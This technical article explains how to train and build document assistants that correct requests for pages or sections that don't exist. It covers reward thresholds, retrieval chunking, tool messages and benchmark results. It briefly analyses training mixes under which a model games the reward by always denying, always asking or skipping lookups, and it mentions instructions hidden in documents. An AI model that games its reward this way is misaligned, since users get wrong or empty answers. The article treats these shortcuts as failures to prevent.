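| 10% | 0.6 | −2.6 | 0 | Answer |
| 50% | −1 | −1 | 0 | Ask or check |
| 90% | −2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | Correct |

If an error loses *c* points, the model should answer when the probability that the location doesn't exist is below 1 / (1 + *c*), correct the request when that probability is above *c* / (1 + *c*), and ask in between. When *c* is 1, both thresholds are 50%, so there is no range in which asking is best. He and Chen's method has a single cut-off at 50%, so it weights the two errors equally and the model never asks. The two errors can also carry different penalties. If a false alarm loses 9 points and a fabrication loses 3, the model should answer below 25% and correct above 90%.

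The calculation assumes that the model always answers correctly when the place exists. If it gets only 90% of those answers right and a wrong one also scores −3, an answer about a real place scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average, and the model should answer only when *p* is below about 17%.

A reward of 0 suits a question to the user because asking it ends the model's turn. After a lookup, the model can still use the result to earn the full point. If a lookup carries a penalty of 0.1 and always shows whether the locator is false, checking earns 0.9, and the model should skip it only when *p* is below 2.5% or above 97.5%. If 2% of locators are false and the model has no other evidence, answering without checking earns 0.92 on average, so the model will learn to skip the lookup. To prevent this, the developer can set the penalty below 0.08 or have the software run the lookup on every request.

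### The share of false locators in training

A model's estimate of *p* also depends on how common false locators were in its training. Suppose half the training requests had false locators, and the model estimates a 75% chance that a particular request has one. The evidence in that request favours a false locator by three to one. If only 2% of real users' requests have false locators, the same evidence makes the chance about 6%, and the model should answer instead of correcting the user.

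The developer can bring the training mixture closer to real use, as InSight-doc did when it reduced unanswerable questions to 14%. But with too few false locators, the model gets little practice at correcting them. The developer can instead train on a mixture with more false locators and adjust the model's probabilities afterwards, which works only if those probabilities are reasonably accurate to begin with.

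The mix of true and false locators in training can also reward bad habits. If more than three quarters of the requests about some kind of document have false locators, a model that can't tell true locators from false ones gets the most reward by always saying the location doesn't exist. If true and false locators are equally common, it gets the most reward by always asking a question. Neither policy helps a user who wants page 9 of a lease.

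### What can go wrong

A rising correction rate can hide several problems, so the developer should look at other measures after each stage of training.

| Problem | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The model denies everything | False alarms rise along with corrections | Add true locators from the same documents, in the same wording |
| The model treats high numbers as false | It denies page 112 of a 300-page report but accepts a missing clause 8 | Use documents of different lengths, with gaps at low numbers |
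| Corrections contain wrong facts | The correction rate is high but correction accuracy is low | Supply the page count, and give no reward for a wrong one |
| Ordinary answers get worse | Scores fall on questions without locators | Mix in ordinary questions, or train for less time |
| The model keeps checking | It makes repeated lookups or asks needless questions | Limit the calls, and charge a little for each |

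None of the training studies checked for the problem with high numbers, but the Cancer-Myth result gives developers reason to expect this kind of shortcut.

A comparison by He and Chen gives clearer evidence that a model can learn to decline without learning why. They tested their method against one that uses a classifier to detect unanswerable questions. When the classifier finds one, the software begins the reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and an untrained 3B model completes the sentence. This system answered or declined when it should have 81.3% of the time, but only 26.0% of its replies had the right content, compared with 30.0% for the model without the classifier.

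If the software writes "There is no page 12, because the lease has" and leaves the model to supply the number, the model may get it wrong. The page count should come from the index. If the model has to write the count and wrongly says "The lease has 10 pages," the reward should treat that as an error even though page 12 does not exist.

Training doesn't always harm ordinary answers. He and Chen's models lost at most 0.64 percentage points on three general tests of image understanding. At the higher resolution, InSight-doc's accuracy on four document tests fell from 68.3% to 64.6% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 72.6% after reinforcement learning.

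After supervised fine-tuning, the model in InSight-doc kept returning to the same page until it ran out of zooms on 10.2% of unanswerable questions at the lower resolution. Reinforcement learning reduced this to zero. A model searching for page 12 could waste its calls in the same way, so the training examples should show it stopping as soon as the lookup returns "absent".

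## Making a retrieval system report a missing place

Even a well-trained model can't correct a request if nothing in its input shows that the place is missing. Many document assistants work from search results, and an ordinary search matches passages by subject, not by page or section number, so it can give the model an accurate passage from the wrong place. Developers can fix most of this problem in the software around the model by keeping page and section numbers with the text and returning a clear message when a requested number matches nothing.

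### How section 5 becomes section 9

Suppose a user uploads a supply contract with seven sections and asks, "What does section 9 say about penalties?" Section 5, *Late delivery*, sets a penalty of €200 a day. A typical system handles the request like this:

1. Before the user asks anything, software extracts the text and cuts it into chunks. One cut falls just after the heading of section 5, so the penalty clause starts a new chunk without its heading.
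2. A small model turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When the question arrives, the same model turns it into an embedding, and the system compares it with those of the chunks.
4. The system passes the closest chunks to the language model. The penalty clause comes first, because the question is about penalties.
5. The language model has a question about section 9 and a clause about penalties with no section number. It replies, "Section 9 sets a penalty of €200 for each day of delay."

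The usual measure of closeness in step 3 is the cosine between the embedding of the question, *q*, and that of the chunk, *c*:

similarity = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The system sorts the chunks by this number and returns the top *k*, with *k* fixed in advance. The formula doesn't check whether section 9 exists, and the search returns *k* chunks even if the contract never mentions penalties.

Discarding chunks with low scores wouldn't remove the penalty clause, which rightly scores high. In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write about 10,000 questions that sound as if a particular news article answers them, although it doesn't. They then searched 2,000 articles with five methods. The article behind the question still came first for 46% to 56% of the questions, and was in the top ten for 75% to 85%. None of the questions was about a missing page or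 section, but the result applies to those too, since a high score means only that the text is related to the question.

A developer can test their system by asking about penalties in section 5 and then in section 9. If the same chunks come back both times, the section number has no effect on the search. Adding keyword search may not help, because it can match a reference to "section 9" of another law.

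The language model could still detect the problem. Peng and colleagues gave six models the article, the unanswerable question and a plain instruction to answer from the document. Only 13.9% of GPT-3.5's replies indicated that the article had no answer, compared with 71.0% of Llama 3.3 70B's. Another prompt raised Llama's rate to 92.0%. Peng and colleagues credit its instruction to reason step by step, but the prompt also told the model to state explicitly when a question had no answer, which may explain much of the increase. They scored these replies only on unanswerable questions, so the test doesn't show whether the prompt caused needless refusals. A reply that said only "the document doesn't mention this" also counted as a success.

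### What happens to the page numbers

In a developer forum thread about OpenAI's file search, *PDF page identification errors with file search on assistants v2 api*, one developer complained that assistants consistently gave wrong answers to simple questions such as what table is on page 4. Another replied that this was expected, because the tool searches extracted text that has no page information.

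According to OpenAI's *file search* documentation, the tool by default split files into 800-token chunks, each overlapping the next by 400 tokens, and gave the model up to 20 chunks, with the minimum score set at 0. By Zhang's figures, the documents in MMLongBench-Doc average 21,214 tokens over 47.5 pages, or about 450 tokens a page. At that density, an 800-token chunk covers nearly two pages, so a system that stored one page number per chunk would often be wrong.

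An 11-page contract would have about 4,900 tokens and make 12 chunks. With a limit of 20 chunks, the model could receive the entire contract and still be unable to determine how many pages it has, because the chunks would overlap and contain no page breaks. The user would reasonably assume that an assistant with the whole contract can identify what is on page 6.

The forum reply suggested converting the PDF to text, then putting a marker such as "§2 ¶3 p. 5" before and after each paragraph. Its writer warned that splitting the text could leave a chunk with the opening marker of one paragraph and the closing marker of the next. Labeling each chunk after the split avoids this.

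OpenAI has since deprecated the interface discussed in the thread, and its *Assistants File Search* page gave 26 August 2026 as the shutdown date. The replacement still seems to identify files, not pages. A sample citation from OpenAI contains the file's name and ID but no page number. The search results a developer posted in *File Search Annotations reference a file rather than a chunk* contain the chunk's text, its score and any attributes the developer set, but no page number either.

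Other companies keep more information about where a passage appears. In *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal*, Solovyev and Dwivedi (2026) announced page-level citations for Google's tool in May. Citations in *File Search*, a tool from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, include a page number and the path of headings above the passage. In the contract example, a citation to page 6 might lead the user to section 5 and reveal the mistake. But the page number comes from a chunk that the search found, so it can't show that some other page doesn't exist.

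### Where to check the section number

Developers can add a check before the search, during it, or after the model writes its reply. The table shows how five designs handle two requests about the contract: the request for section 9, and a request for the penalties in section 4, which exists but doesn't mention any.

| Design | Section 9, which doesn't exist | Section 4, which has no penalties | Main cost |
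|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on each chunk | The model can notice if the labels include the total | The model can see that the clause is from section 5 | A few extra tokens per chunk |
| A filter on the section number | The search finds nothing | The search can't find section 5 | A label on every chunk, and often a second search |
| A tool that opens a named section | The tool reports that it is missing | The model reads section 4 and finds no penalties | An extra step, and a model that uses it |
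| The whole document in the prompt | The model can see where the contract ends | The model can find both sections | The full text with every question |
| A check of the finished reply | Code can catch "Section 9 sets a penalty" | Code has to compare the text as well as the number | A delay, and sometimes a second draft |

Labels are the cheapest improvement. Each chunk could begin with a line such as "Section 5 of 7, Late delivery, page 6 of 11".

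*Beyond Top-K* provides evidence that copying context into chunks works but has limits. The paper uses a 780-page Indian government financial report in which each figure takes its unit from a heading, typically 13 lines above. Of the 2,000-character chunks that contained figures, 18.0% had no unit. Copying the nearest relevant heading into each chunk reduced this to 0.3%. However, about 28% still had no financial year at any chunk size, because the report gives the year only once for a table that runs over many pages. Section labels should therefore come from the location index rather than a search of the nearby text.

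A filter uses the same labels to restrict the search. Code reads "section 9" in the request, searches only chunks with that label and finds none, which clearly signals a problem. If the software then repeats the search without the filter so that the user gets some answer, the model receives the penalty clause and the original failure returns. The second search is useful, especially when the user has paired a real section with the wrong content, but the software has to give the model the reason for that search and the source of the results.

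This filter is awkward to build in some hosted tools. The filters described in OpenAI's *File search* guide work on attributes of whole files, so a developer would have to upload each section as a separate file and record its number as an attribute. That is practical for a few standard contracts but tedious for documents that users upload themselves.

### Tools that open a named place

A tool that opens a page or section by number avoids the similarity search. *PDFTriage* (Saad-Falcon, Nenkova and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 an outline of a document and five functions. Four fetched the text of a named page, section, table or figure, and the fifth ran an ordinary search. The study compared this system with one that searched whole pages and another that searched 100-word chunks. Hired workers wrote 908 questions about 82 documents, and 12 annotators ranked the three systems' answers.

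The annotators ranked PDFTriage's answer first just over half the time, compared with a third expected by chance. They rated its accuracy at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for page search and 3.4 for chunk search. It also retrieved less text, an average of 1,568 tokens against 3,934 for chunk search, although the outline adds to its total.

When asked which file formats a document lists under a particular heading, chunk search returned an answer that the document didn't specify them. PDFTriage opened the section and listed all nine. Poor access to locations can therefore cause a system to report existing content as missing, as well as to invent content that doesn't exist. PDFTriage still depends on the model choosing the right place to look, and it opened the wrong section when asked to summarise "the second paragraph".

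The study came close to testing missing locations. Saad-Falcon and colleagues told question writers that a good trick question might refer to "non-existent tables, figures, or sections". But the published shares of the ten question types total 100% without trick questions, and the paper gives no results for them. Questions about structure, such as the main point of section 5, made up only 3.7% of the total, or about 34 questions. GPT-3.5 was also an old model when they presented the work at a conference in November 2024.

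The study's "clarity" scale is easy to misread, because annotators used it to rate whether an answer said "I don't know" or claimed to have too little context. PDFTriage scored lowest on it, at 2.0 against 2.3 for chunk search, so it seems to have declined to answer slightly less often. That is good for questions about real sections, but declining more often might be better for questions about missing ones.

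*Beyond Top-K*, a more recent paper, reports separate results for its six questions about structure, which it calls navigation questions, and its five unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have false premises, such as that a statement gives an interest rate when it gives only amounts of interest. The paper's system, READ, lets Gemini 2.5 Pro list files, view an outline, search for exact words and read numbered lines. The table compares READ, two variants of it and four other systems, all using the same model.

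| System | Navigation questions right, of 6 | Unanswerable questions answered anyway, of 5 | All 51 questions right | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 3 | 2 | 58.8% | $0.058 |
| READ without the outline | 5 | 2 | 66.7% | $0.040 |
| READ with strictly literal search | 4 | 0 | 66.7% | $0.043 |
| Keyword search | 4 | 2 | 51.0% | $0.020 |
| Keyword and embedding search combined | 4 | 3 | 29.4% | $0.022 |
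| Agent with repeated embedding search | 3 | 0 | 27.5% | $0.050 |
| Embedding search | 3 | 4 | 15.7% | $0.023 |

Embedding search, the method in the contract example, answered four of the five questions that had no answer. The agent that could repeat its embedding searches answered none of them, but it also declined eight that did have an answer, so it may just have been cautious. With five questions, a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

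READ did no better than plain embedding search on navigation, and it did better without its outline than with it, though only by two questions. The software that converted the report to text had damaged many of the headings, so the outline was a poor guide to the document. An outline built from bad headings could also lead an assistant to deny that a real section exists.

The comparison with embedding search is a little unfair, because that system received only eight chunks. With 16, it got 35.3% of the questions right, still well behind READ. Plain keyword search wasn't significantly worse than READ and cost about a third as much. The researchers also wrote the questions for their own system, and all of them are about a single report. None of the examples they give mentions a page or statement that the report lacks.

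READ took 31.4 seconds per question on average, compared with 12.7 for embedding search, because it made nearly five tool calls. Checking a section number should be much faster, since it needs one lookup and no language model. The software can do it before the first search.

Some systems now direct the model to this kind of tool. Under the instructions in *Locate, Judge, Read* (2026), the model must find a numbered figure or table with a dedicated function "rather than guessing with search". To answer how many figures a document has, it must fetch the complete list instead of counting search results. These are instructions, not test results, but the reasoning is sound because search results are only a sample of the document and can't show that a figure is missing.

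Yang, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *ALDEN*, trained a model to choose between searching and opening a page by number, because search handles requests such as "see page 12" badly. Their system improved accuracy by an average of 9.14% over the strongest alternative on five sets of document questions. During training, before any deduction for repeats, opening a page earned a reward of *e*^(−*d*), where *d* is the page's average distance from the pages with the answer. If only one page had the answer, opening the page next to it earned 0.37. This encourages the model to look near the answer, but the formula assumes that every page it opens exists. A developer who uses this reward has to decide separately what happens when the model asks for page 12 of an 11-page file.

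Coding agents routinely open files by line number, so they are an obvious place to test whether a system reports a missing line. No published test seems to include a question about, say, line 240 of a 200-line program.

### What the tool should return

A tool that finds no section 9 shouldn't return an empty string or the nearest section without comment. A bare "not found" is also poor, because it could mean that the section is missing, that the search found nothing about penalties or that the file failed to load. For the contract, the tool could return this:

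```
status:     ABSENT
requested:  section 9
document:   supply-contract.pdf, 11 pages
sections:   1 to 7 (complete list)
last:       section 7, "Governing law"
text:       none
related:    section 5, "Late delivery", page 6
            "The supplier shall pay EUR 200 for each day of delay."
```

The message repeats the requested section so that the model can't confuse it with an earlier request. It also states that the list of sections is complete, which justifies a firm denial. It includes the related passage because the user asked about penalties, and the label shows that this passage isn't section 9.

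The message contains facts but no instructions. Developers often train models to distrust instructions inside tool results, because an attacker can hide instructions in a document. The instruction to correct the request when the tool returns "ABSENT" should therefore be in the assistant's standing instructions or the tool's description.

The same request now goes differently:

1. Code finds "section 9" in the question and looks it up. The index lists sections 1 to 7, so the result is "ABSENT".
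2. The software searches the whole contract for penalties and finds the clause in section 5. It adds the clause to the message under "related".
3. The model reads the message and replies, "The contract has seven sections, so there is no section 9. Section 5, on late delivery, sets a penalty of €200 for each day of delay."

The language model and the chunk with the penalty clause are the same as before, but the model is now told where the clause came from and that the section the user named is missing.

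For a page, the message needs both the printed numbers and the positions in the file. *DocScope* keeps these separate in its citations, with one field for the position and another for the printed number. The instructions in *AgenticOCR* (2026) tell the model that users usually mean the printed number, and that it should use the position only if the page has no number. This is a sensible default, though the instructions cite no data on what users mean. If the contract has an unnumbered cover sheet, the tool could return:

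```
status:         AMBIGUOUS
requested:      page 12
printed pages:  1 to 11 (no printed page 12)
file pages:     1 to 12 (file page 12 is printed page 11)
```

Without the second line of numbers, the assistant might deny that page 12 exists to a user whose viewer shows it as page 12.

Other problems need their own messages, because each calls for a different reply.

| What happened | What the tool should return |
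|---|---|
| The user asks about penalties in section 4, which has none | The text of section 4, then the penalty clause with its own label |
| The software couldn't read two scanned pages | "UNKNOWN", with the numbers of the two pages |
| The search service is down | "UNAVAILABLE", and a statement that the software hasn't checked the document |

If document search is unavailable, Aleph Alpha's tool answers without using the documents or giving citations, and it reports no error. This may not matter for a general question, but a user who asks about section 9 could get an invented penalty from a model that has no access to the contract.

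### Putting the whole document in the prompt

For an 11-page contract, the simplest design is to skip the search and give the model the full text, with page marks and a page count. At 450 tokens a page, the text is about 5,000 tokens. The model can then read sections 4 and 5 together, which helps when the user names the wrong section. The developer still needs the location index to produce the page marks and count.

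Models are more likely to make up answers when the documents are longer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on prompts containing up to 200,000 tokens of documents. A program generated the documents from a database, so Roig knew every correct answer and didn't need a language model to judge the replies. Some questions asked about people or things that none of the documents mentioned, or about details that a particular document left out. The table shows how often four of the models, each at its best settings, made up an answer to these questions.

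| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens, where the typical model invented about a quarter of its answers. At 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%, but part of this apparent rise comes from comparing different models, because Roig could test only 11 at that length and GLM 4.5 wasn't among them. Following the same model across lengths is a fairer comparison. Qwen3 Next got slightly worse, while GLM 4.6 went from performing well to inventing most of its answers.

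With 32,000 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90.0% of questions about a fact in a single document, but made up answers to 53.0% of questions about things that weren't there. A developer who tests an assistant only on real pages would miss the made-up answers.

None of Roig's questions was about a missing page or section. Such questions should be easier to answer if the prompt includes a page count. The results also exclude closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. The results are still a good reason to run the lookup in code for long files, since a code lookup's accuracy doesn't depend on how much text is in the prompt. By the same estimate of 450 tokens a page, 32,000 tokens is about 70 pages and 200,000 is about 440.

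### Checking the finished reply

Attaching sources to an answer doesn't make it correct. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve real cases and laws. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support them, between 17% and 33% of the time. When asked a question with the same false premise as Taranukhin and Shwartz's prompt about Justice Ginsburg's dissent, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and added more false information. Another Thomson Reuters tool made up a statement in the federal bankruptcy rules, which is similar to inventing a section of a contract. These products have changed since then, so the rates are of historical interest.

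Newer models still often give the right answer with the wrong source. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs. Each model had to mark the exact paragraph, table or figure that supported its answer. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers alone, but 59.0 when both the answer and the source had to be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86.1 to 76.0, and Qwen3.6-Plus from 85.9 to 17.5.

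Marking an exact region is harder than naming a page, so models are better at finding the right page than these scores suggest. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*, the Gemini 3 models found the right page over 87% of the time, while Qwen3-VL-235B, the best open model, found it just under 58% of the time. The article also reports that giving a small Qwen model only the relevant pages or document raised its score by more than 13 points, which is another reason to open a named section directly.

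Every question in CiteVQA has a real source, because Ma and colleagues kept a question only if hiding some part of the document stopped a model from answering it. CiteVQA therefore doesn't test missing locations, but its results bear directly on the contract. If a model often can't identify where its own answer came from, the software should take the section number from the chunk's label instead of asking the model for it.

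A final check can compare the locators in the reply with the evidence. *DocPilot* (2026) instructs its checking step to mention page numbers only if they appear in the supporting evidence. A similar rule for sections would reject "Section 9 sets a penalty of €200", because none of the evidence comes from section 9.

But a crude version of the rule would also reject "There is no section 9". The tool's message solves this because it contains the number 9 and marks it as absent, so the code can allow "section 9" in a denial that the section exists and block it anywhere else. A language model may have to identify these denials, since "Section 9 does not set a penalty" contains "not" but still implies that the section exists.

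The check also needs a standard for accepting that something is missing. *DocPilot* checks separately whether the evidence supports the answer and whether the search covered enough of the document, and requires a yes to both. For the answer "There is no section 9", a complete list of the contract's sections can meet the second condition, but a few chunks about penalties can't, however relevant they are.
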